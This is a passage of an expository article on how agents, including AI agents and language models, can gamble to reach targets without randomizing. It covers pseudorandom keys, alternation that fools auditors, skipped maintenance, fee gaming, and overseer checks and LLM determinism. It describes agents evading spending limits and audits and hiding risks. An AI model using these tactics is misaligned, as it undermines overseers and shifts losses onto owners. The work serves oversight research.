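Lyapunov's convexity theorem guarantees that such a set exists for any finite number of measures. If several quantities are spread over a space with no lump at any single point, each part of the space has a vector listing how much of each quantity it contains, and these vectors form a convex set. Some part therefore contains exactly half of every quantity, and another contains exactly 40%. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that, on the kinds of space they consider, Lyapunov's theorem is the one-step case of their own.

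*Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) used an extension of Lyapunov's theorem to show when a statistician does not need to randomize. The statistician sees data from one of finitely many possible distributions and must choose among finitely many decisions. If the distributions are atomless, every randomized procedure has an equivalent nonrandomized one, because the data themselves contain enough chance. *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) later removed most of the restrictions on the decisions and the losses.

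The proof is harder with many steps, because changing the action in one state also changes which states come later. Feinberg and Piunovskiy show that any deterministic policy can be changed gradually into any other without a jump in its results. So with one measure, the results of deterministic policies fill an interval that includes every value a mixture could reach. They then extend this to more measures, one at a time.

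*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) cites the theorem to justify searching only among deterministic policies when a controller has to respect limits on averages. The theorem also implies that, in a finely varying environment, an agent banned from randomizing can still achieve any finite list of averages it could have achieved by randomizing. The probability of reaching a target is one of those averages, so the ban would not stop the agent gambling for the target.

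### How much noise the agent needs

Real clocks and sensors have finitely many digits, so they are never exactly atomless, but the approximation improves quickly with each added bit. With $n$ independent fair bits, the agent sees one of $2^n$ equally likely patterns. By choosing A on as many of these as it likes, it can give A any probability that is a multiple of $2^{-n}$.

Suppose the average budget is 40 instead of 50, so the probability of A can be at most 0.4. The table lists the best a deterministic agent can do.

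| Fair bits visible | Patterns on which it chooses A | Probability of success | Shortfall from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 102 of 256 | 0.3984 | 0.0016 |
| 16 | 26,214 of 65,536 | 0.399994 | 0.000006 |

With an unlimited supply of bits, the agent can choose A with probability exactly 0.4. It reads the bits as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and chooses A if that number is below 0.4. It can stop at the first bit that differs from the corresponding binary digit of 0.4, which takes two bits on average. Cox and Obłój use the same idea in a proof, with the early wins and losses of the random walk as the bits.

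The bits don't have to be fair. If no single pattern of bits has a probability above $\varepsilon$, the agent can add patterns one by one to a list of those for which it chooses A, stopping when the next would push the list's total probability over the limit. The total is then within $\varepsilon$ of the limit. For a sensor that outputs 1 with probability 90%, the most likely pattern of fifty independent readings has a probability of only about 0.5%.

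### Where other players come in

Noise is less useful against an opponent who can also observe it. An opponent who knows the agent's rule and can read the clock the agent uses can predict what the agent will do. The agent then needs a source of randomness that the opponent can't observe.

*Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) identifies games in which a player doesn't need to randomize. The player wants some condition to hold over the course of play, such as reaching a target state, and the opponent, if there is one, wants to prevent it. A player's strategy can use everything that player has observed so far, so the analysis doesn't cover agents that forget past observations.

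| Game | Can deterministic strategies match randomized ones? |
|---|---|
| One player who sees everything | Yes |
| One player who sees only part of the state | Yes |
| Two players who take turns and see everything | Yes, to within any margin, however small |
| Two players who take turns, at least one with a partial view | Not always |
| Two players who move at the same time | Not always |

For a single player, the proof is the sealed-envelope argument from the previous section. One of the paper's examples shows that this argument can fail when the player has an opponent and can't see everything. The player repeatedly faces one of two situations that look the same but call for different actions, and the opponent, who sees everything, influences which one comes up. No deterministic strategy wins, but a player that picks an action at random has a one-half chance of choosing correctly on each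 visit, so it eventually wins with probability 1.

They also show that, in some games, players can create chance in a world that has none. Suppose two players each pick 0 or 1 at the same moment, and the next state depends on whether the picks are equal. If either player flips a fair coin to choose, the two possible next states are equally likely whatever the other player does. A deterministic agent can therefore get a fair lottery by always picking 0 against a player who flips a fair coin, because the ban on randomizing applies only to the agent.

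The timing of an agent's random choices can also matter. Cristau, David and Horn (2010), in *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?*, describe a game in which a player who can't observe her own actions has to choose the same action twice in a row without becoming predictable. She reaches her target with probability at most one half if she tosses a new coin at each step, but with probability 1 if she draws a long random plan before the game starts. In another of their games, a player who observes nothing reaches the target with probability one quarter by tossing a coin at each decision, but with probability 0 by tossing once at the start. So a rule that bans random choices during a run and lets the agent begin with a random seed might stop the second player but not the first.

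### Alternating over time

An agent that makes the same decision many times may not need noise. If the limit of 50 applies to average spending per round, the agent can choose A in odd rounds and B in even ones. It then alternates between spending 100 and 0, and succeeds in half of the rounds. An agent that has to deliver an average of exactly 14 per round can alternate between 0 and 28. Its average is then exact after every second round, whereas with a coin flip each round, the average would only get close to 14 after many rounds.

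Plain alternation gets the average slightly wrong if later rounds count for less. Suppose each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. An agent that starts with A gives it a weight of 1/1.9, or about 0.526, and its weighted average spending is 52.6. In *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) give a method for getting the average exactly right, which they credit to an earlier paper by Sorin. The agent tracks the weight each action has received so far and always picks the one furthest behind its share. With equal shares and a factor of 0.9, the first eight choices are A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B.

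The method can reproduce any mixture of $m$ actions exactly if the factor $\delta$ by which each round counts less than the last satisfies

$$\delta > 1 - \frac{1}{m}.$$

For two actions, each round must count more than half as much as the one before. If that ratio is close enough to 1, some sequence also keeps the average of the remaining rounds close to the target at every date, so an auditor who starts checking partway through would find nothing unusual. Game theorists use these sequences to replace a coin flip that all the players can see. *Refundable Deposits* (2026) is a recent example.

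Alternation doesn't help an agent that has to reach a single threshold. It sets how often the agent takes an action over many rounds, but the final total is still fixed. If the threshold is 100 and the total is below that, the agent fails every time.

### Betting on facts the agent does not know

A threshold agent can gamble in a world without physical chance if it finds someone who will bet on a fact it does not know. For example, it could bet on a digit of π so far out that neither party can compute it before the bet closes. The agent stakes its 40 on the digit being 0, 1, 2 or 3, and receives 100 if it is right. As far as the agent can tell, its chance of winning is 0.4 and the bet is fair. But the digit has always been fixed, the agent's policy is deterministic, and a slow computer can settle the bet.

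A language model makes a bet of this kind when it answers "15 June" to a question about an unknown birthday, and the test's scoring rule sets the payoff. An agent makes much the same bet when it submits an untested program because only a working program earns the reward.

Repeated runs will not reveal such a gamble, because the uncertainty was only in what the agent knew when it chose. If the agent bets on the same digit each time, it ends with 100 in every run or 0 in every run, so an overseer will find no spread in results across identical runs.

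This also limits how well the trick can meet a budget that applies on average. An agent that chooses A whenever one particular distant digit is even will spend 100 every time or nothing every time, so the operator's accounts will not average 50. To average 50, the agent has to use a different digit for each run, for example one that depends on the date.

Cryptography offers a more practical supply of unknown facts. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic computation that stretches a short random key into a long series of bits that nobody without the key can predict in a reasonable time. In *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015) study how many random bits players need in repeated games. One example is matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Against opponents with unlimited computing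 power, a player needs random bits in proportion to the number of rounds, both in matching pennies and in every other repeated game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Against opponents with realistic computing power, a short key is enough if pseudorandom generators exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. An agent with a secret key can thus be deterministic at every step and still be unpredictable to everyone else.

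### Where the restriction holds

A ban on randomizing does limit what the agent can achieve when it has few distinct observations, little noise and only one decision to make. Feinberg and Piunovskiy point out that with finitely many states and actions, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state produce a finite set of result vectors, while randomized policies can produce every mixture of them. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) gives an example in which nothing outside the player is random, so each deterministic strategy leads to one course of play, and none gives the same payoffs as a mixture of others.

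The average-budget agent is in this position if it decides once and always sees the same screen. A little noise on the screen restores only part of what the agent lost. If the screen has a lamp that is red in 10% of runs and green in the rest, the agent can choose A on red and succeed with probability 0.1, far short of 0.5. Alternation can't help, because there is no second round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that the same is nearly true when later rounds carry little weight, since the result is then roughly that of the first action.

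The replacement theorems also apply only when a policy has to meet a limited number of conditions. Dvoretzky and colleagues give counterexamples with infinitely many possible distributions, where randomized procedures have no deterministic equivalent unless further restrictions hold. An agent that had to match a coin's performance under every possible distribution of its noise might fail for the same reason. This probably matters little in practice, because most agents have to meet only a few conditions.

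Banning randomization adds nothing for a threshold objective, even when a single player starts from a known state and every action has one definite result. Chatterjee and colleagues note that such a player can either reach the target with certainty or not at all.

For a ban on randomization to bind under an average budget, the overseer also has to remove substitutes for randomization, which are easy to overlook. For example, hiding the clock from an agent that approves or rejects invoices achieves little if the invoices have serial numbers, because the agent can approve only the even-numbered ones.

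## Finding the risky situations an agent can create

An agent that can't randomize and has no betting table or price chart to use can still gamble through its work, since most work involves some risk. It can choose a riskier way of doing the work or skip a precaution.

Suppose an agent runs a small plant and must have at least 100 in the plant's account at the end of the month. It has 105, and a pump is due for a service that costs 10. If the agent pays for the service, it ends with 95 and fails. If it skips the service, there is a 20% chance that the pump breaks down before the end of the month, which would cost 80 and leave 25. Otherwise, it ends with 105. Skipping the service lowers the agent's average total from 95 to 89 but raises its chance of reaching the target from 0% to 80%.

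The agent follows a deterministic policy of skipping the pump's service whenever paying would leave it with less than 100, and nobody has offered it a bet. The only randomness is in how the pump wears. Other ordinary decisions create risk in the same way.

| What the agent does | What it stakes | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an uncertain project over a safe one | The sure result of the safe project | Whether the project works |
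| Skips maintenance | The cost of a breakdown | Whether the machine lasts until the deadline |
| Delays a repair, such as a fix for a known security hole | The data behind the hole | Whether an attacker finds it first |
| Cancels insurance | The value of whatever the policy covered | Whether a fire or theft happens |
| Shifts a sale into another period | The discount that persuades the customer, and the other period's result | The accounting calendar, with no chance needed |

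When an agent gambles, it often risks something that belongs to somebody else. If the pump breaks a day after the deadline, the plant's owner pays for it, but the agent has still reached its target.

### Entrepreneurs who have no lottery to buy

Hopenhayn and Vereshchagina (2003), in *Risk taking by entrepreneurs*, model business owners who gamble through their choice of project. They wanted to explain why the data show no premium for private businesses, which by standard estimates should return at least 10% more than shares on the stock market to make up for the extra risk. Earlier explanations assumed that entrepreneurs are unusually tolerant of risk or too optimistic, but the owners in this model are risk-averse and have realistic expectations.

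Each period an owner invests some of their own money in one project. All the projects have the same average return, but they range from completely safe to very risky. After the return comes in, the owner either stays in business or quits for an outside option, such as a job with a wage, which is better only for owners with little wealth. Each option has a concave payoff curve, but because the owner can choose between them, the owner's payoff follows the higher of the two curves and bends upward where they cross. An owner with wealth near that point would gain from a fair lottery and, since none is for sale, uses a risky project instead.

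The best project follows the concave envelope. A straight line touches the job's curve at some lower wealth $w_1$ and the business's curve at some higher wealth $w_2$. If the owner's investment would be worth $m$ on average, and $m$ lies between these points, the best project has $w_1$ and $w_2$ as its only outcomes and succeeds with probability

$$p = \frac{m - w_1}{w_2 - w_1}.$$

With $w_1 = 20$, $w_2 = 100$ and $m = 40$, for example, the project succeeds a quarter of the time, and the owner takes the job if it fails. Hopenhayn and Vereshchagina prove that projects with more than two outcomes would not improve on this.

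Owners above a certain wealth choose only safe projects, so the model predicts that small firms fail more often than large ones and that the small firms that survive grow faster. Both predictions match earlier studies of firms. The published version, *Risk Taking by Entrepreneurs* (Vereshchagina and Hopenhayn, 2009), adds that impatient owners have a stronger incentive to take risks.

This is indirect evidence, since small firms could also fail more often because they have less cash to survive a bad month. The model's assumption that every owner can choose from a full range of equally profitable projects is also generous, but a threshold agent needs only one project that sometimes ends at or above the target.

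### Imitating skill by selling insurance

An agent that cancels its insurance saves the premium and carries the risk itself. It can also earn premiums by insuring other people. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows how a fund manager with no skill can produce the track record of a very good one by selling such insurance.

Their example is a manager called Oz, who starts with $100 million of investors' money. Oz sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if a certain event happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The event has a probability of 10%, so a fair price is $100,000 per option. Oz keeps all the money in government bonds that pay 4%, which lets him sell about 111 options and still cover them if the event happens.

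If the event doesn't happen (90% probability), the fund grows to $115.5 million, a gain of 15.5% in a year when bonds returned 4%. If it does happen (10% probability), Oz pays the buyers $111 million, and the investors are left with about $4.5 million in interest. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any gain above the bond rate. Over five years he can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees. The fund has a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of closing after five years without a crash, in which case nobody learns what he did.

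Because Oz sells the options at a fair price, his average return before fees is only that of the bonds. To multiply the fund by $x$ relative to bonds in one year, he needs a fair gamble that takes 1 to $x$ or to 0, and it succeeds with probability $1/x$. This is the same calculation that gave the agent with 40 a 0.4 chance of reaching 100. Over $T$ years,

$$P(\text{record } x_1, \dots, x_T) = \frac{1}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_T}.$$

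Now suppose a skilled manager beats bonds by 10% every year for ten years, turning 100 into 259 relative to bonds. An imitator achieves the same record with probability 100/259, or 38.6%. No statistical test can tell the two records apart, so an investor can judge only by how many managers of each kind there are. If 100 out of 1,000 managers are skilled and 900 are imitators, about 347 imitators will still have a perfect record after ten years. A manager with that record therefore has only a 22% chance of being skilled.

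Waiting longer helps, but slowly. It takes 32 years for 95% of the imitators to crash. If skilled managers beat bonds by only 2% a year, it takes about 150 years.

The usual reforms of managers' pay don't solve the problem. Even if the fund pays the 20% bonus only at the end of the ten years, an imitator running a $100 million fund with bonds at 5% collects about $43 million if the fund survives, or about $17 million on average once crashes are included. (Foster and Young give the $43 million as the expected value, but it is the payment if the fund survives.) Making managers own part of the fund doesn't deter a risk-neutral imitator either, because fair gambles don't change the average value of the imitator's share. Penalties for losses could work in principle, but managers would have to lock up money in advance to guarantee payment. Skilled managers could earn high returns on that money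 themselves, so any penalty large enough to keep out risk-neutral imitators would keep out skilled managers too.

Foster and Young's published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled from unskilled managers. Makarov and Plantin's *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015) proposes contracts intended to remove the incentive to fake skill.

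A company that judges a software agent by its record has the same problem as the investors. A coding agent that skips slow tests will look faster than a careful one until a serious bug reaches users, which may take years.

### Moving results between periods

If a target returns every period, an agent can gamble without randomizing, by moving output between periods. Suppose a salesperson sells 60 each quarter and gets a bonus for every quarter with sales of at least 100. Without changing when sales occur, the salesperson never gets a bonus. But sales over five quarters total 300, so if the salesperson can persuade customers to sign earlier or later, three quarters can have 100 and the other two nothing. The salesperson then gets the bonus in 60% of quarters, which is the height of the concave envelope at 60. Barron and colleagues prove that shifting output over time in this way is equivalent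 to taking risks in their model.

Oyer (1995), in *The Effect of Sales Incentives on Business Seasonality*, looked for such shifts in the sales of manufacturing firms. Apart from the ordinary calendar cycle, sales were higher at the end of a firm's fiscal year than in the middle, and lower at the beginning. In many industries average prices also fell towards the end of the year, but not by enough to explain the whole pattern. The size of the effect varied with the type of product, the method of distribution and how often salespeople changed jobs. It is hard to tell from firm-level results whether salespeople changed the timing of orders or worked harder as the deadline approached. Oyer's explanation allows for both, since all salespeople can vary their effort but only some can influence when customers buy.

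Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, had more detailed data, from a leading seller of business software. The data covered close to 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over about seven years, according to Kwak (2014) in *The Cost of Comp Plans*. Commissions in this industry rise steeply with sales. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) describes a typical scheme, in which a salesperson earns 2% on quarterly sales of $100,000, 8% on $1 million and 25% on $8 million. The scheme has no single target, but it pays less for two equal quarters than for one very good and one very bad quarter with the same total. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would help their commission. The resulting mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of its revenue.

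Not every bonus has this effect. Steenburgh found that bonuses mainly made salespeople work harder. The difference may depend on how much control salespeople have over dates and prices, which would fit Oyer's explanation. Software agents that send invoices or close support tickets often have considerable control over dates.

### Agents with little left to lose

The AI assistant in the first section, which ignored any fall in its user's satisfaction below zero, comes from a study by Jarne Ornia and colleagues. They model an agent that has a budget $b$ of some resource and must stop if the budget reaches 0. In each round, the agent picks one of several actions whose odds it knows, and the reward, which may be negative, changes the budget. They call this a survival bandit, after the "bandit" problems in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines.

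A reward of $R$ counts as $\max(-b, R)$. With the best play afterwards, the value of action $a$ in round $t$ is

$$q_t(b, a) = E[\max(-b, R_a)] + \sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b, a)\, v_{t+1}(b'),$$

where $v_{t+1}(b')$ is the value of starting the next round with budget $b'$. The first term contains the cap on losses, and the second rewards survival.

The theorems describe when each term dominates. If few rounds remain and the budget is small enough, the agent becomes risk-seeking. It then picks the action with the best average gain, counting every loss as zero, however large the losses could be. If many rounds remain and the budget is small, it picks the action most likely to keep it going, even if its rewards are lower. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward.

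One of their examples has two coins. A silver coin always pays 1, and a gold coin is equally likely to win or lose 10. In the last round, gold is worth $5 - b/2$ on average to an agent with a budget $b$ of at most 10, which beats silver if $b$ is below 8. With a starting budget of 1 and three rounds, choosing gold first gives an average final budget of 6.875, compared with 6.5 for choosing silver first. With ten rounds, always choosing silver gives 11, while choosing gold first gives 10 on average. Banning randomization would make no difference here either.

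They also computed the best policies for a problem with ten randomly generated actions and for the AI assistant, and found a similar pattern in both. Agents with low budgets exploited the cap on losses when few rounds remained and became overcautious when many remained.

They then tested five language models on the coin game, all now well behind the best models. When the game had three rounds and the models were told to take as much time as they needed, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold, and the two without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. When told to answer quickly, the reasoning models chose silver in the three-round game too.

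This suggests that a more capable model is more likely to find a gamble of this kind, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer the trial as an illustration, not a statistical result. The prompt also told the models to maximize their expected returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro capped the loss at the budget in its calculation for three rounds but counted the full loss of 10 in its calculation for ten, so its correct answer is weak evidence that it understood the longer game.

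Punishing bad outcomes more heavily has no effect on an agent that can't lose more than it has. The proposed alternative is to reward a safer action, which is certain to work only if the safer action and the risky one have no outcomes in common. For example, the AI assistant can ask the user for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral, so a large enough reward for leaving users neutral will stop it from giving the risky answer. If it could only choose between a moderate and an extremely detailed answer, a reward for satisfying users would encourage both, because both usually satisfy the user.

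Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose. In the assistant example, the agent stops choosing the risky answer once it plans between 100 and 200 rounds ahead. This wouldn't help with a pure threshold agent facing a deadline, because it values nothing after the deadline. The analysis also assumes a single resource and an agent that knows all the odds and plans perfectly.

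### Why a list of forbidden gambles is never complete

Agents can find substitutes for the gambles an overseer lists and forbids. Suppose regulators banned the all-or-nothing options that Oz sells. Foster and Young point out that a manager could sell an ordinary option on a share index and buy another with a slightly higher trigger price. Both trades are common, and together they have nearly the same effect as the banned option.

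Many gambles consist of doing nothing. To stop the plant agent from gambling this way, the overseer would have to list everything it must do as well as everything it must not do, with an entry for every part that can wear out.

A general rule against actions that make results less certain would cover all these cases, but it would also forbid launching a product or trying a new method. Even skipping maintenance is sometimes right, such as when the plant will close next month. A narrower rule could forbid only gambles that lose money on average. That would stop the plant agent, but not Oz or the entrepreneurs, whose gambles break even on average.

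An overseer also cannot tell from one result whether an agent was gambling. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plant agents skip the service and 950 pay for it, and that the chance of a breakdown is 20% for an unserviced pump and 2% for a serviced one. On average, 10 of the agents that skipped the service and 19 of those that paid have a breakdown, while the other 40 gamblers have a good month. Most breakdowns therefore happen to careful agents, and most gamblers give nobody a reason to investigate.

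Intent is even harder to establish. Some managers sell insurance against rare events to deceive investors, and others because they believe they can outsmart the market. Foster and Young note that investors get essentially the same result either way. So a rule that applies only to deliberate gambling would miss much of the harm.

### Checking before the result comes in

An overseer who checks before the result comes in can see the gamble itself instead of inferring it from the outcome. On the day Oz sells his options, his accounts show that a single event could cost the fund everything except the interest. The plant's maintenance log shows the missed service while the pump is still running. At the software company Larkin studied, managers could have compared each discount with what the deal would add to the salesperson's commission that quarter. Foster and Young similarly find in *Gaming performance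 fees by portfolio managers* that delayed bonuses and clawbacks fail unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies.

If the agent is software, the overseer can also run a copy of it in a simulated plant and change only the account balance. If the copy pays for the service with 130 in the account but skips it with 105, the target is probably the reason, since the pump is the same. The overseer may learn more from a few such comparisons than from years of results, provided that the agent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the real plant.

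Reports have to be frequent, though. A manager needs to gamble only once per reporting period and can do it within a day, so a month-end statement may show only bonds. Foster and Young also expect that more complex versions of Oz's scheme would be hard to detect even in a detailed audit.

Risky projects are harder to catch than missed services because someone has to estimate the odds, often the agent itself. An agent that needs a risky project to reach its target has a reason to describe the project as routine, so the overseer needs an estimate from another source.

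## Removing randomness from a deployed language model

Some agents do gain from randomizing their own choices, such as an agent whose spending limit applies only on average, so an overseer may still want to remove internal randomization. This takes several steps in a deployed language model because randomness can enter when the server picks the next word, when it does arithmetic, and when a tool returns a result.

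### Temperature zero

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score $\ell_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. The server turns the scores into probabilities

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

and draws the next token from them. $T$ is the temperature. Lowering it concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest scores, and at zero the server skips the draw and takes the top token. If a model would approve an invoice with probability 40% and reject it with probability 60%, it should now reject it every time.

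In practice, temperature zero alone doesn't give identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, for answers of 1,000 tokens each. The model produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

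The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it splits up long sums. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. With one request in the batch, two processors share a sum of four numbers and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds the numbers in order, as $a+b+c+d$. The results can differ in the last digits. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which one scores highest, and every later token depends on that one.

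The server is deterministic in the sense that the same batch always gives the same result, but users don't control who else is using it, so its load is effectively random to them. When a model's two best options are almost tied, the load can determine which one it picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can also change responses. The problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of the reasoning.

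### Reproducible arithmetic and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The fix slows the server. In a test with 1,000 requests to a smaller model, the standard server took 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better kernel for one operation reduced this to 42, which is 38% less throughput than the standard server. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a 61.5% loss of throughput, but that figure is the increase in time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the team behind SGLang, an open-source server, adopted the kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* puts the overhead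 in SGLang at about 34%.

The slowdown can be larger under other conditions. Zhao and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 74% on large models, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case where a single request that needed determinism slowed down its whole batch, cutting throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* proposes generating tokens the fast way, checking them afterwards with a fixed procedure and redoing any that fail. CoRun keeps the fast kernels but always runs them on batches of the same size, filling empty places with dummy entries, and it processes each new prompt alone. One step of generation for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds on the standard server, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun works best on a busy server, since a lone request would run in a batch made up mostly of dummy entries.

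A server's "deterministic mode" may not make every model deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared logits bit by bit on two popular servers, vLLM and SGLang, each with two deterministic set-ups. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. One matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches, and in none of the 90 comparisons between runs that split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. A difference in a logit's last digits often leaves the chosen token unchanged, but sooner or later such a difference will change one. Their own server, Vosti, has a machine-checked proof of determinism and matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

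### A fixed seed

Servers sample tokens using a pseudorandom generator, whose key is called the seed. If the arithmetic is reproducible, the same prompt and seed produce the same tokens at any temperature. Zhao and colleagues tie the generator to the request rather than its position in the batch, so other requests can't use up its random numbers. They guarantee identical output only if the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between GPUs stay the same.

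A seed makes a run repeatable, but the agent can still randomize. If the operator draws and records a new seed for each run, an auditor can reproduce any run exactly, but an agent with an average budget can still take the expensive action in half of its runs. Using one seed for all runs fixes the random outcome only while the prompt stays the same. Even a new date in the prompt may change the length of the model's reasoning, and then a different random number determines the final choice. Temperature zero is better for an agent that is not supposed to randomize, and seeds are more useful for audits.

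Replay helps with the test from the previous section, in which an overseer runs a copy of the plant agent with a different account balance. With the same seed and reproducible arithmetic, any change in the agent's behaviour must come from the new balance. But even a trivial edit can change the agent's reasoning, so the overseer should repeat the comparison with several seeds and wordings before concluding that the target caused the change.

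### Tools that supply chance

An agent that can call a random-number function can randomize its choices at any temperature. Removing the function achieves little if the agent can run code, because most programming languages include one. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) notes that generated code commonly sets its own seed, which would make it return the same number every time, but an agent can avoid this by leaving the seed out.

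Some agents need random numbers, for example to pick invoices for a spot check. The operator can supply these in a form that an auditor can replay. Joshua Foster (not the co-author of *The Hedge Fund Game*) did this in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), where he offered models a random-number tool. The program running the experiment computed each number from a master seed, an identifier for the decision and the position of the draw. It never showed the models the seeds, and an audit later replayed every draw.

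Clocks and network responses are harder to control. An operator can give the agent the date without the time, or freeze the clock for the whole run, and can record network responses and replay them in tests. But recording doesn't remove chance from the original run. If the agent bet on a share price, a replay will show the same price and the same bet, even though the price was uncertain when the agent bet. An agent that trades or deals with customers needs live responses, and it can use any of them to randomize its choices. It can use temporary file names and the order in which parallel tasks finish in the same way.

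### How well models randomize unaided

If the operator removes every tool that supplies chance but leaves the temperature at 1, the server still draws each token at random. Even so, the model usually has difficulty randomizing. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked a model 200 times to toss a coin and got heads 85% of the time. Stating the desired odds can make the bias worse. For a choice with odds of 70 to 30, the top two logits should differ by about 0.85. They differed by 6.5 without the stated odds and by 14.75 with them. A gap of 14.75 makes the top option over two million times as likely as the second.

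Foster tested six models in November 2026, none of them its maker's strongest. Three were open models that he ran himself (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). In the simpler of two tasks, the prompt asked the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise. He used nine probabilities from 1% to 99% and twelve versions of the prompt, which varied the letters and their order. The model made each decision in a new conversation. Each open model made 480 decisions per probability, and each commercial model made 120.

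When the models reasoned before answering, they nearly always picked the more likely letter. Haiku and Gemini did so in all 960 decisions with unequal odds, and Luna in all but 6, though following the stated odds exactly would have produced the less likely letter about 166 times. Gemma and Qwen never picked the less likely letter in 3,840 decisions each, and Nemotron picked it 46 times. Reasoning doubled Qwen's average error from 9 to 18 percentage points. A higher temperature helped Qwen somewhat when it answered immediately, but did not make any of the open models match the stated odds.

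The other task was a one-shot game of matching pennies with unequal prizes. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. The prizes, with Row's first, are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $ku,\ u$ | $u,\ 2u$ |
| Bottom | $u,\ 2u$ | $2u,\ u$ |

In equilibrium, each player's odds must leave the other indifferent between two actions. Column is indifferent if Row plays Top half the time, whatever $k$ is. If Column plays Left with probability $q$, Row is indifferent when

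$$qku + (1-q)u = qu + (1-q)2u,$$

which gives $q = 1/k$. So when Row's prize for Top and Left rises, Column should play Left less often and Row should change nothing.

Foster set $k$ to 2, 4 or 8 and the base prize $u$ to a hypothetical $10, $100 or $1,000. At $k=8$, the reasoning models played Top in 95% to 99.7% of decisions as Row, close to the 96% of human subjects who did so in an earlier experiment. At $k=2$ they played Top about half the time, but only because they nearly always picked the action listed first in the prompt, and Foster had varied the order. Many replies worked out the equilibrium correctly and then settled on a single action. One Gemma reply stated that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then added, "But since I have to pick one", and played Top.

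He then repeated both tasks with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The models decided whether and how to use it. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between how often a model chose an action and how often it should have.

| Model | Stated odds, without and with tool | Game, without and with tool | Game decisions using the tool at $k=4$ and $8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
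| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8, 2.1 | 17.3, 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7, 2.7 | 19.5, 4.8 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5, 3.0 | 17.1, 12.0 | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6, 0.9 | 18.5, 19.1 | 7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4, 1.4 | 22.2, 8.5 | 62% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7, 1.0 | 25.2, 5.4 | 94% |

Even a perfect randomizer would show gaps of about 2.5 and 1.9 points at the commercial models' sample sizes, and about 1.3 and 1.0 points at the open models' sample sizes. So with the tool, all six models followed the stated odds about as closely as a perfect randomizer would. In the game, only Haiku came that close, and Gemma mostly ignored the tool once the prizes were unequal.

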